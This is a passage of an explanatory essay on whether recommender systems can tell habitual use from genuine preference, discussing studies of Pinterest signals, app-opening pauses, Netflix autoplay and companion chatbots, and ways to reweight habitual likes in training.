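Suppose Ines usually sees 100 Pins in a day and clicks on 10. One day she sees 300 and clicks on 21. Her clicks have more than doubled, but her click rate has fallen from 10% to 7%. If people who browse a lot tend to come back, the number of clicks will predict her return simply because it reflects how much she browsed. Once the team adjusts for browsing, clicks no longer predict her return for this reason. The change of sign shows that a raw count can measure exposure, not that clicking is bad for people.

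Even the signals that stayed positive predict only that people will use the site more. A person who goes from one active day a week to three may have found the site helpful, or may be forming a habit. Wang and colleagues also report that people return sooner after longer sessions, and treat this as support for giving a reward to actions that lead to long sessions. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, either p or q can make a session long, and a quick return doesn't show which one did.

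Pinterest has used the results to reward saves, downloads and other actions later in a session, as well as engagement with new interests. It also penalizes looks at a Pin that are very short and lead to nothing further. The penalty first applied to looks of under one second for everyone, and retention and engagement trends turned negative among less active users. After the team lowered the limit to half a second for that group, the trends turned positive and total time spent rose by 0.35%. The penalty may remove some careless or habitual taps from the training signal. But the main measure of success was the number of sessions with at least one action such as a search, a save or a closer look at a Pin, and Karl could do any of these out of habit. All the outcomes in both papers measure use, and neither paper reports asking users whether the extra time was worthwhile.

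### Many goals fit the same behavior

Better signals and larger experiments would not be enough to infer a person's preferences from behavior alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behavior into a "reward function", which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behavior if the observer is free to choose the planner.

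The proof takes one line. For any goal, imagine a planner that ignores it and always produces the behavior that the observer saw. Karl's morning tap therefore fits all of these accounts:

| What Karl wants | How he turns it into action |
|---|---|
| To tap the app at eight | He does what he wants |
| Nothing at all | He taps at eight regardless |
| Not to tap the app at eight | He does the opposite of what he wants |
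| To get to work by bicycle | An old habit makes him tap at eight |

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't help if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. The first three accounts are about as short as any can be, since each needs little more than a record of what Karl does. For any sensible account, there is one of similar length that reverses both his goals and his planning. They argue, but don't prove, that the accounts people find reasonable are longer, because those accounts have to specify a person's biases and their strength.

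The result applies even after we rule out the implausible account that Karl does the opposite of everything he wants, because several believable accounts can fit the same behavior. If he watches train videos until one in the morning, he may value them more than sleep, or he may have failed to stop. A devaluation experiment doesn't settle the question by itself either. When Karl keeps tapping during the summer closure, the observer can say that he has a habit or that he likes looking at an empty timetable, just as defenders of hidden goals can always propose another one.

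People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An observer can't derive these from behavior alone. Kleinberg and colleagues make such an assumption when they treat System 2's preferences as the user's own, and so do Agarwal and colleagues when they equate utility with the effects that fade slowly.

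### Assumptions and data that narrow the choice

One way to narrow the possibilities is to assume a specific form for each system. Masatlioglu and Vu (2026), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, assume that System 2 always picks the option the person likes best, and that System 1 picks at random in proportion to a weight w, which may reflect how familiar or eye-catching each option is. System 2 controls a share α of choices. The chance that the person chooses option x is then

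(1 − α) × w(x) / (total w of all the options)

plus α if x is the best option available. They prove that choices from every menu of two or three options are enough to recover α, the weights and the person's whole ranking.

Their numerical example shows how misleading a simple count can be. In a video version of the example, a person chooses between a documentary and some clips. System 2 controls 20% of choices and prefers the documentary, but System 1 gives each clip three times the documentary's weight.

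| Options | Documentary | Each clip |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary and one clip | 40% | 60% |
| Documentary and two clips | 31% | 34% |
| Documentary and three clips | 28% | 24% |

An analyst who had seen only the smaller menus would rank the documentary last, because the person chose it least often every time. Under the model, the change in its share when a second clip is added shows that it is the favorite. If System 1 made all the choices, adding the clip would reduce the documentary's share and the first clip's share by the same proportion. But the documentary's share falls proportionally less, because System 2 makes 20% of the choices and picks the documentary however many clips there are.

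This method requires a platform to show people many different small menus while their tastes and System 1 weights stay the same, and a changing feed rarely meets those conditions. The formula also doesn't establish whose ranking it recovers. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that it fits a person who follows a recommended ranking in a share α of choices and otherwise picks at random. For that person, the "best" option would be the one the platform ranked first.

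Another approach adds users' ratings to the data on their choices. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives each item an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. Both values affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but the model assumes that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices.

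Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.3 in Karl's choices and 0.8 in his ratings, and temptation has the remaining weight in each. A documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a clip scores 2 for enrichment and 8 for temptation.

| | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 |
| Clip | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 |

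Karl watches the clip but would rate the documentary higher. If the platform knew the weights, it could calculate each item's enrichment and temptation from the two scores.

Anwar and colleagues note that users may not watch the most enriching items, so they don't advise platforms to recommend only those. One of the researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Their recommender therefore accounts for what else the user might do. It may offer something fairly tempting to a person who would otherwise scroll aimlessly, but nothing tempting to a student who should be preparing for an exam. In simulations and on a public set of movie ratings, it did better than systems that ignored temptation.

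The claim that ratings are more reflective than choices is again an assumption about what people want. It is reasonable, but it could fail if people rate documentaries highly because they think they ought to like them. The model also doesn't distinguish temptation from habit. If Karl plays the same channel every night out of habit, without finding it appealing, the model could only explain his choice as temptation.

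### Simulated users with a known balance of control

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, include habit directly, but in simulated users. Each user has a model-free learner, which stands for habit, and a model-based learner, which stands for goal-directed control. The user combines the stored values of the first with the planned values of the second:

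value of an action = m × planned value + (1 − m) × stored value

where the researchers choose m. Using the stored value to represent habit is debatable, given the results of the gold-hunting game.

The simulated user moves between healthy activities, neutral states, short and long sessions on social media, and the unpleasant aftereffects of overuse. A short session can turn into a long one, and in one case the chance of this is 50%. The recommender has two parts. One earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use.

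The team compared this recommender with one that had two engagement-seeking parts, running 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. With the engagement-seeking version, users who found most content addictive mostly settled into what the team calls addictive behavior, while users who found the content mostly non-addictive gradually left. Adding the part that discourages long sessions reduced addictive behavior, but many users eventually left. Letting both parts learn from every interaction gave the best results, with more users alternating between social media and healthy activities.

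These findings come from a small simulation in which the researchers decided which states were healthy and how harmful overuse was. The recommender also never has to infer whether a visit is habitual. It earns points for discouraging long sessions whatever their cause, so it would discourage one that a user had planned and enjoyed.

The simulation could still help with inference, because the researchers know each user's value of m. They could hide m, give a method like that of Agarwal and colleagues only the visit times and recommendations, and check whether it can tell visits that come from stored values from visits the user planned. If the method fails on these simple users, it would probably fail on real ones too. Even if it succeeds, it would still need a test on people, whose habits may not follow the simulation's rules.

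## Asking users, adding a pause and tracking chatbot use over time

A company can use models of return visits to estimate what Karl wants from the times of his taps. It could also ask him, make him wait a few seconds before an app opens, or track his use and his answers over several weeks. These methods provide information that a click log lacks, but none of them measures habit directly.

### Asking people about their habits

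Many psychologists measure everyday habits with the Self-Report Habit Index, which Bas Verplanken and Sheina Orbell published in 2003. It names a behavior and asks people how far they agree with 12 statements about it. Some statements describe the behavior as automatic, for example as something "I do without thinking" or "I start doing before I realize I'm doing it". Others are about how often people do it, whether it is part of their routine, and whether it is typical of them. A shorter version keeps only four items about automaticity.

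The choice of statements matters. The table shows invented answers from Ines and Karl to five of them, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

| Opening the transit app is something I... | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| do frequently | 7 | 7 |
| do as part of my daily routine | 7 | 7 |
| have been doing for a long time | 7 | 7 |
| do without thinking | 2 | 6 |
| start doing before I realize it | 1 | 6 |

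Ines averages 4.8 on the five items, above the middle of the scale, although she checks her train on purpose every morning. On the last two items alone, she averages 1.5 and Karl averages 6. Anderson and Wood describe frequent repetition as a cause of habit, and automaticity as a consequence. An index that averages repetition and automaticity will give a fairly high score to anyone who does something often.

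Even the automaticity items don't measure whether people still want the result. A company can therefore learn something from a high score about how the action starts, but not whether the user would be glad to stop doing it.

People may also be unable to answer accurately. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people know the result of an intuitive decision, such as that the nachos look better, but often don't know how they reached it. Karl can probably report that he found himself looking at the departures screen, but he is less likely to know whether the hour, the kitchen or a moment of boredom prompted him. The article suggests that recommenders combine what people say with their clicks and searches, the sentiment of the content and the speed of their interactions. A company could then check these measures against each other, since each is imperfect. A fast tap, for example,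 can be deliberate.

### When people mispredict their own behavior

The habitual posters Anderson and Wood observed on Facebook expected to post more after positive feedback, but feedback did not measurably speed up their posting. Frequent posters in the researchers' survey about the redesign made a similar prediction, which did not match the old records. These mismatches suggest that people predict their behavior from their goals and overlook their habits.

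The evidence from feedback is the better of the two because the same people made the predictions and did the posting. But it doesn't show that they were wrong about themselves, since experienced posters may respond to likes too slowly for a one-week study to detect.

Even if the posters were wrong about what they would do, that doesn't mean they were wrong about what they want. Karl might predict that he will stop opening the transit app when the line closes, and then keep opening it. His statement that he has no use for the departure times would still be good evidence of what he wants. A company would need both that statement and his continued taps to diagnose a habit, so it should ask people what they want and observe for itself what they do.

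### Asking what people would ideally choose

To test what happens when a recommender follows people's stated wishes, Khambatta and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built systems that made real-time recommendations based on either a person's actual preferences or their ideal ones. In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, the systems that followed ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, were more likely to say their time had been well spent, and were willing to pay more.

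The first two of these benefits were self-reported, as were the ideal preferences, so both may reflect what people think they ought to like. Willingness to pay is somewhat better evidence because people have to put a price on the experience.

Milli and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users more posts that were emotional and hostile to their political opponents than a chronological feed did. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility, but may also have favored posts that agreed with their own views.

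Both experiments show that engagement can differ from what people say they want, but neither shows that habit causes the difference. Participants in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment were using a new system, so they had little chance to form a habit of using it. Temptation is just as likely to cause such a difference, and many habits are consistent with what people say they want.

| | The person would choose it on reflection | The person would rather not do it |
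|---|---|---|
| Habitual | Fastening a seatbelt | Opening a transit app that is no longer any use |
| Not habitual | Checking whether today's train is late | Watching a tempting clip for the first time |

Asking users whether they are satisfied separates the columns of this table, and asking how automatic their use is helps to separate the rows. A company can't tell which habits its users would want to keep unless it asks both.

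People can answer such questions most accurately at the moment they act. In SciLogs' *How to stop overusing your phone*, the developers of MindPhone describe an app that asks people, every time they unlock their phones, either why they want to use the phone right now or what they want to do afterwards. Some users type an answer, and others only think about the question. The developers tested the app with 28 people for two weeks. According to *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, MindPhone made people more aware of their phone use and reduced habitual use, especially among those with more problematic use at the start.

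If Karl typed "no reason", the company would learn something it couldn't learn from his tap. But people who have to give a reason may invent one, or may put the phone away to avoid the question. Asking can change the behavior, so the company can't assume that the answers describe what people do when nobody asks.

### A pause before the app opens

*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) describes an app called one sec, which interrupts people without requiring an explanation. Users choose the apps they want to open less often, such as Instagram. When they next try to open one, they see a breathing exercise, which lasts six seconds by default. Then they see how much they have been using the app, with one button to continue to it and another to give up on opening it.

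*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) uses data collected from 280 users over six weeks. On average, users gave up 36% of their attempts to open an app after one sec interrupted them. They also made fewer attempts over time, 37% fewer by the end than in the first week. Together, the two changes reduced actual openings by 57%. Time gives the 57% as the fall in attempts, which was 37%. Users also reported being more satisfied with how much they used the apps. Riedel makes one sec.

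The 57% drop may include openings that users wanted as well as habitual ones. Suppose a user made 100 attempts in the first week and gave up 36 of them, leaving 64 openings. In the sixth week the user made 63 attempts, which led to 43 openings, 57% fewer than the original 100 attempts would have produced without the pause. That is also about a third fewer than the 64 visits that had seemed worth a six-second wait in the first week. Some of the lost visits may have been habitual visits that the pause didn't stop at first, while others may have been visits that the user wanted, but not enough to keep waiting for them every day.

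The field study also compared users only with their own earlier behavior. People probably install an app like this when they are unhappy with how much they use their phones, which may be when their use is unusually high. Their attempts might then have fallen over six weeks anyway. This could explain part of the 37% fall in attempts, but not why users gave up 36% of attempts after seeing the pause.

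Grüning and colleagues ran a preregistered online experiment to find out which part of the interruption mattered. The 500 participants could watch popular video clips from social media. The option to give up reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced viewing, but a message encouraging people to deliberate did not. If the pause worked mainly by making people think about their goals, the message should have helped, so having an easy way to stop seems to have mattered more. Participants watched the clips in an unfamiliar setting, without the icons and routines that might trigger a habit on their own phones. The option to give up and the delay still reduced viewing, which suggests that they reduce other behavior as well as habits.

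### What happens after months of pauses

Haliburton and colleagues analyzed an average of 13.4 weeks of data from each of 1,039 people who were already using one sec. The data contained about 1.3 million attempts to open an app, more than 80% of them for social media. Users gave up on 33% of these attempts.

Over the months, users tried to open apps less often but gave up on a smaller share of their attempts. Comments from a survey of 249 users suggest two explanations. One user said they had at first opened apps mindlessly and often turned back, but now usually continued because "I tend to have an objective". Another had grown used to the wait, so it stopped them less than it had at the start.

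If the first explanation is right, the habitual attempts have disappeared from the log, and the remaining ones give the company better evidence of what the user wants. If the second is right, the wait has become one more step in the routine, and an opening after the pause is little better as evidence than an opening without one. The fall in total attempts favors the first explanation, but each could be true of some users.

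The records also come only from people who had kept the app long enough to join the study. People who deleted one sec because they found the pauses useless or infuriating would be missing, so the results probably overstate how well it works across everyone who tries it.

About 27% of the users had at least one gap of more than two days. Haliburton and colleagues treat these gaps as breaks from one sec and found that they were most likely to begin on a Friday. In the first hours after a gap, users made many attempts to open their chosen apps, then quickly made fewer. The old habit may have returned while the pauses were off. However, the records include only attempts that one sec interrupted. A user who spent a weekend hiking without opening Instagram would also have a gap, and repeated attempts to open it on Sunday night would be a sensible way to catch up.

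### Why giving up doesn't prove a habit

A person who gives up after six seconds probably didn't want the visit very much. But a delay makes every visit more expensive, including visits that people want. In general, people should continue only if

value of the visit > cost of waiting

Suppose the transit company adds a six-second pause to its app. Karl gives up because he realizes he has no reason to look. Ines still wants the information, but she is hurrying up the station stairs and gives up because it's faster to look at the departures board. The log has the same entry for both of them.

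Some of one sec's users reported this kind of drawback. One had left Snapchat without a pause because they often needed to open it quickly to take a picture. Another found it difficult to add a pause to Instagram because messages from friends arrived in the same app as the content the user was trying to avoid.

A company could separate the two effects by randomly varying the length of the pause. If people give up because they don't want to wait, they should give up more often as the wait gets longer. If they give up because they notice they have no reason to be there, even a very short pause should have most of the effect. The percentages below are invented.

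| Length of pause | People like Ines give up | People like Karl give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2% | 50% |
| 6 seconds | 15% | 55% |
| 20 seconds | 60% | 70% |

The existing records from one sec can't provide this comparison, because users set the length of the pause themselves, from 3 to 60 seconds. Someone who wants to stop using Instagram may choose a longer pause and also give up on opening the app more often, even if the extra seconds make no difference.

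Karl's row of results would still not prove that he has a habit, because a sudden impulse to see something new can also fade within a second. Continuing does not prove a deliberate choice either, since someone can learn to sit through a breathing exercise and tap "continue" without thinking.

### Switching off autoplay

Autoplay does the opposite of adding a pause, because it removes a moment when people would otherwise have to act. On Netflix, the next episode starts after about five seconds unless the viewer stops it. With autoplay off, the button for the next episode still appears, but the viewer has to press it.

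*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested the effect of autoplay on 76 regular Netflix users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned half to switch autoplay off and half to leave it on. A browser extension checked that they kept to their setting for the 10 to 17 days of the study. Afterwards, the participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, who used the six months before the study as a baseline.

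| Measure | Typical level before the study | Estimated effect of switching autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | About 50 minutes | 21.0 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 55.9 minutes | 17.6 minutes less |
| Time between videos in a session | About 1 minute | 24.4 seconds more |
| Time between sessions | About 18 hours | No clear change |

The 21 minutes are a difference between the groups. Both groups watched more per day than they had before, perhaps because the study reminded them of Netflix, but the increase was smaller in the group without autoplay. Sessions became shorter in that group and stayed about the same length in the other.

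The figures are less precise than they look. The researchers judged how unusual the results were by comparing them with 164 periods from the baseline, each as long as the study. Neighboring periods share all but one of their days, so the six months contain only about 16 separate periods of 11 days, which is a small number for estimating how much a group's viewing normally varies. The direction of the effect on session length is still believable, because the extra seconds between episodes show that people had to do something they hadn't done before.

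If the lost 17.6 minutes were habitual viewing, then a viewing habit must be easy to interrupt by making people press a button. But with autoplay on, the next episode may play without any response from the viewer, and the records can't show whether anyone was watching. Some of the lost minutes may have been episodes that played while people were asleep. Six participants mentioned using Netflix to relax or fall asleep, and others played it in the background while gaming or crocheting.

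Switching autoplay off had no clear effect on the time between sessions. Starting a session is the part of viewing that a time or place is most likely to trigger, so this result fits the idea that a person can have a habit of turning on Netflix after dinner that doesn't depend on how the evening ends. But the study was too small and short to rule out a modest change.

About half of the people who had switched autoplay off planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off. They made these plans before they knew the results. One wanted to stay in bed without having to find the remote. Another had become more aware of how many episodes they were watching, and often wouldn't play the next one if they were busy cleaning. Since watching less was an inconvenience to one viewer and a benefit to another, a company can't treat a fall in viewing as proof that people are better off.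 Before the study, 62% had disagreed with statements favoring autoplay, even though all of them had it on. Keeping a default setting is evidently weak evidence that someone prefers it, but people who complain about a setting won't always change it.

### Liking and wanting a chatbot

Surveys and pauses usually record what people think or do on one occasion. Following the same people for several weeks can show whether they keep returning to something after it has become less enjoyable. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure people get from an experience, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes want something more while liking it less. This is common in accounts of addiction, though it can also happen in milder forms.

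Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for such a separation in chatbot users. They made five versions of a language model, which differed in how strongly their replies encouraged a relationship with the user, by adding or subtracting a "steering vector", a pattern in the model's internal activity that made its replies warmer or colder. Warm replies included expressions of feeling and of interest in the user, while cold ones were formal and impersonal.

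The team recruited 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned them to the versions. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their personal lives or about UK politics. After each conversation they rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100, including one from "boring" to "engaging".

In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for how engaging they felt. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from first session to last, that comes to

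19 × 0.17 ≈ 3.2 points lost by the warm versions

19 × 0.19 ≈ 3.6 points gained by the cold versions

More than half of the change therefore came from people enjoying the cold chatbots more over time. Enjoyment of the warm ones fell by only about 3 points out of 100. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between warm and cold versions at any stage. A developer who collected ratings after one conversation would still have badly overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth. Meta's developers trained on hearts that users gave to individual replies, which raises a similar problem.

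To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked people each Friday how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On average, agreement was 6 points higher for the warm versions than for the cold ones. It rose over the month in every group, and faster with warmer versions. People who had used warm versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Yet over the same month, people came to feel less understood by the chatbots, especially the warm ones, and warmth had no detectable benefit for their emotional or social health.

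Sadness is an indirect measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot, so the same statement may have meant something different to them by then. It can also be normal to feel sad when something enjoyable ends. But the study ended for every group, so that alone can't explain why sadness rose faster with the warmer versions.

At the end, the team also let people choose between finishing the study at once and spending extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. 44% said goodbye, though the payment was fixed and they earned nothing for the extra time. They had reported much more sadness than the others, which suggests the sadness question measured something real. But warm versions did not, on average, get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, partly because the coldest version got a fairly high number. People may also have kept talking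 out of politeness, curiosity or a wish to complain. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, about 16% felt worse about it afterwards.

Kirk and colleagues found that liking fell while wanting rose in 23% of participants, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, an increase of about 4 percentage points. When they compared people who talked about their personal lives with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one, the estimate was one more for every 11. But the team classified people by the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by half a point in a month could count as much as someone who had come to find the chatbot tedious.

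### Why this isn't a devaluation test

Wanting something without liking it can look like a habit in a log, because in both cases people come back for something they no longer enjoy. Suppose Karl talks to a chatbot every night. If he looks forward to it all afternoon but is bored within minutes, he wants the conversation more than he likes it. If he opens the chatbot because he has sat down on the sofa, without having looked forward to it, he has a habit. Repetition and familiar cues can strengthen both tendencies, and he may have some of each.

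A devaluation test would have to make the conversation unwanted and then see whether Karl kept opening the app. Kirk and colleagues didn't make the chatbot's replies worthless, and the people with the most worrying pattern wanted the conversations more. If they had kept returning, they would have been pursuing something they still wanted, even if they enjoyed it less than before.

The study couldn't have measured persistence, because it paid people to attend. Participants earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week, and could miss only one session a week. About 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end. This high return rate is weak evidence about the chatbot, since people would have had the same reasons to return to a boring one.

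The experiment does show that people's reactions can change in different directions over a few weeks. A single satisfaction score can't capture that, so a developer would need to ask separately whether people enjoyed a conversation, whether they wanted another one, and whether they thought it had been worth their time.

### Whether continued use is a habit

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, looked at what people did after the payments stopped. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play New York Times word games, including Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent screenshots as proof. The researchers predicted that the chatbot would not be more "habit-forming" than the games.

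Four weeks after the study ended, the team asked people whether they had kept using the chatbot or playing the game. Of the 65 chatbot users who replied, 14 (22%) said they had, compared with 40 of the 65 game players (62%). Some of these people had stopped within days. When asked, 6 of the chatbot users and 26 of the game players said they were still doing so.

This is good evidence that three weeks of Replika did not leave most people unable or unwilling to stop. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that warm chatbots made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship. The results are compatible because Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, while the Replika study compared a chatbot with word games. A person's intentions can also rise by a few points without leading to any visits.

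But the result doesn't show that word games are more habit-forming. People may have continued because they enjoyed the games, which offer a new puzzle every day and take only a few minutes. Some may have been playing them before the study. Playing every morning can be as goal-directed as Ines's weekly dance class.

Stopping doesn't show that people had no habit, either. During the study, the researchers sent reminders, paid up to $10 extra for each week of daily use and checked the screenshots. All of this ended on the same day. If a reminder was the cue that led someone to open Replika, the visits could have stopped because the cue had disappeared, and they might have resumed if the reminders had come back.

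The design resembles Acland and Levy's gym experiment but had no group without incentives. Guingrich and Graziano gave both groups the same incentives for different activities. To test whether three weeks of practice made people more likely to use Replika later, they would need a third group with access to the chatbot but no paid practice. Even then, a lasting effect could come from people discovering that they liked Replika.

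A better measure would be whether people keep visiting when they have nothing left to gain. Wordle can be used to test this because it has one new puzzle a day. Suppose Karl solves it at breakfast but opens the game again at lunch and after dinner. If he remembers that he has finished, isn't checking his statistics and doesn't want to play anything else, those extra visits are better evidence of a habit than four weeks of solving the puzzle each morning. Replika users never reach an equivalent point, because the chatbot can always reply again.

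## What a system may do with a diagnosis of habit

Suppose a video company has run tests like these and is fairly sure that Karl opens its app every night out of habit. It still has to decide how to count those openings when it trains its recommender. Psychologists disagree about whether habits have anything to do with what people want. If habits don't, deleting the openings would make sense.

### Do habits serve goals?

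Wood and colleagues argue that a familiar setting can trigger a habit without any goal. In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, Kruglanski and Szumowska argue instead that every habit serves a goal. They say habits do respond when that goal loses value or becomes harder to reach, but more slowly, because people pay less attention to the results of routine actions.

Some of the best evidence for Wood and colleagues' view comes from an experiment they describe, in which frequent runners recognized the words "running" and "jogging" faster after a subliminal reminder of the places where they usually ran. Reminding people of their own reasons for running had this effect only among occasional runners.

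The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the same data. Participants practiced pressing keys for points, then learned that different keys would now earn points. They switched easily, which suggested that they had been pursuing points. Wood and colleagues reanalyzed the response times and found that people were slower on the items designed to create habits, as if they had to suppress the old response first. But they acknowledge that the comparison was not ideal because participants had practiced every item extensively. De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023), some of whom had run the original study, call the reanalysis misleading and say that a more detailed one supports the goal account.

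An engineer doesn't need to wait for this debate to be settled. Wood and colleagues accept that a habit can still produce a result the person wants, as a seatbelt habit does. Kruglanski and Szumowska accept that a habit may now serve a different goal from the one that created it. On either view, the company can't infer what Karl wants tonight from his habit of opening the app. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* suggests replacing the general question with the narrower one of which parts of an action depend on goals.

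### The cost of stopping

In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath offer a reason why habits only sometimes respond to a change in value. They review experiments in which a cue for a reward makes people work harder for that reward. In one of their own, participants learned which symbols predicted red or yellow lemonade and which keys earned each drink. Eder and Dignath then used an additive to make one lemonade taste bad. When participants had to drink what they earned right after each test block, the symbol for the bad-tasting lemonade no longer made them press for it. The symbol's effect also disappeared in the first block when participants could take the drinks away in bottles, but it came back in the second.

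Milder changes, such as letting smokers have a cigarette before the test, usually left the effect of the cue intact. Eder and Dignath suggest that people override a cue only when

expected benefit of overriding it > cost of the effort

They acknowledge that they fitted this explanation to results they already had. The participants had also never practiced pressing a key in response to a symbol, so the experiments concern cues more than habits in the strict sense.

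If the explanation is right, Karl's nightly opening shows only that stopping himself isn't worth the effort on any one night. That is very weak evidence that he wants to be there. Small losses of time can also add up. Twenty pointless 30-second visits a day take about 61 hours a year. Karl might be glad to get those hours back even though no single visit is worth resisting.

Eder and Dignath also separate the immediate result of an action from its more distant ones. Tom, whose after-work beer appeared earlier, may not care how tonight's beer tastes, but he wants to enjoy his evening, and the beer is part of that. Karl may similarly want to unwind before bed without wanting any particular video. A recommender could then reasonably learn that he likes something restful at that hour, but it should learn much less from which clip he played.

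### Wanted and unwanted habits

Washing hands is a habit most people are glad to have. *The Determinants of Reported Personal and Household Hygiene Behaviour*, which modeled survey answers from many countries, concluded that people wash and clean largely automatically, in response to cues such as visible dirt. Being too busy or hungry can interrupt the routine. A review, *Behavioural factors influencing hand hygiene practices*, found that building habits is key to keeping people washing, as long as they have soap and water. Largely automatic behavior can still change with people's concerns. The review cites a study of more than 6,000 adults in 14 countries, in which people washed more when COVID-19 cases had risen over the previous two weeks.

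Late-night scrolling is harder to judge. *Relationship between Problematic Smartphone Use, Sleep Quality and Bedtime Procrastination* cites interviews by Nauts and colleagues, who found that some people put off going to bed deliberately, some without noticing and some according to a plan. Suppose Ines works an evening shift and has decided to spend half an hour at midnight watching videos as her free time. Karl means to sleep at eleven but loses track of time and scrolls until half past twelve. Both may have a strong habit, since they scroll on the same sofa at the same hour every night, but only Karl's conflicts with what he intended.

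When people are tired, they are more likely to act on habits, both those that help them reach their goals and those that get in the way. In a study that Wood and colleagues describe, people tired themselves by using their non-dominant hand for everyday tasks such as answering the phone. On those days they performed more of both kinds of habit. Another study used motion sensors to record people's exercise for two weeks. On days when people had little intention of exercising, those with stronger exercise habits were more active. If a fitness app discarded their workouts from those days, it would lose evidence of a habit that many of them had probably worked hard to build.

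### Dropping, weighting, modeling and asking

A company has several ways to treat events that look habitual. Most recommenders that predict likes learn by minimizing an error such as

loss = −Σ w [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all the posts a user has seen. y is 1 if the user liked the post and 0 if not, p is the predicted chance of a like, and w is the weight of that example, which is normally 1.

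Karl's likes for the photographer show what changing the weights does. Of every ten posts, he likes one because he enjoys it and eight out of habit. If the model predicts the same chance for every post by the photographer, the loss is smallest when that chance equals the weighted likes divided by the total weight:

p = (1 + 8w) / (2 + 8w)

where w is now the weight of a habitual like.

| Treatment of the eight habitual likes | Predicted chance for the photographer | What it assumes |
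|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.90 | A habitual like is as good as any other |
| Quarter weight | 0.75 | It is weaker evidence, but still in the photographer's favor |
| Dropped | 0.50 | Those eight posts would have pleased Karl as often as the other two |
| Counted as "not liked" | 0.10 | Karl wanted none of those eight posts |

The railway historian, whose posts Karl likes only when he enjoys them, still has a chance of 0.40, so only the last treatment puts the historian first. Giving habitual likes less weight leaves the photographer ahead, because even a like with a small weight raises the prediction. Dropping those likes also leaves the photographer ahead, though the prediction then rests on only two posts. The company has to decide what Karl would have thought of the eight posts he liked without looking, which the log doesn't record.

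Another option is to model habit separately. The company could assume that a habit produces a like with chance h, whatever the post contains, and that otherwise Karl likes a post with chance g, which reflects his interest:

p = h + (1 − h) × g

With p = 0.9 and h = 0.8, g is 0.5, the same as when the company drops the habitual likes. The company would rank posts by g and use p only to predict what Karl will do. This keeps all the data, but g depends heavily on h, which the company has to estimate separately, such as through a trial that moves a cue. If it estimated h at 0.85, g would fall to 0.33 and the historian would come first. If it estimated h at 0.7, g would rise to 0.67.

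The remaining option is to ask the user. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) explains why prediction alone isn't enough. It defines a person's error as the difference between the choice they make and the one they would make after careful thought with the information available. Standard recommenders rely on the assumption that these errors average out to zero for a given person and situation. Habitual errors don't, since Karl's habit only ever adds visits, so a more accurate predictor may just reproduce the error more closely.

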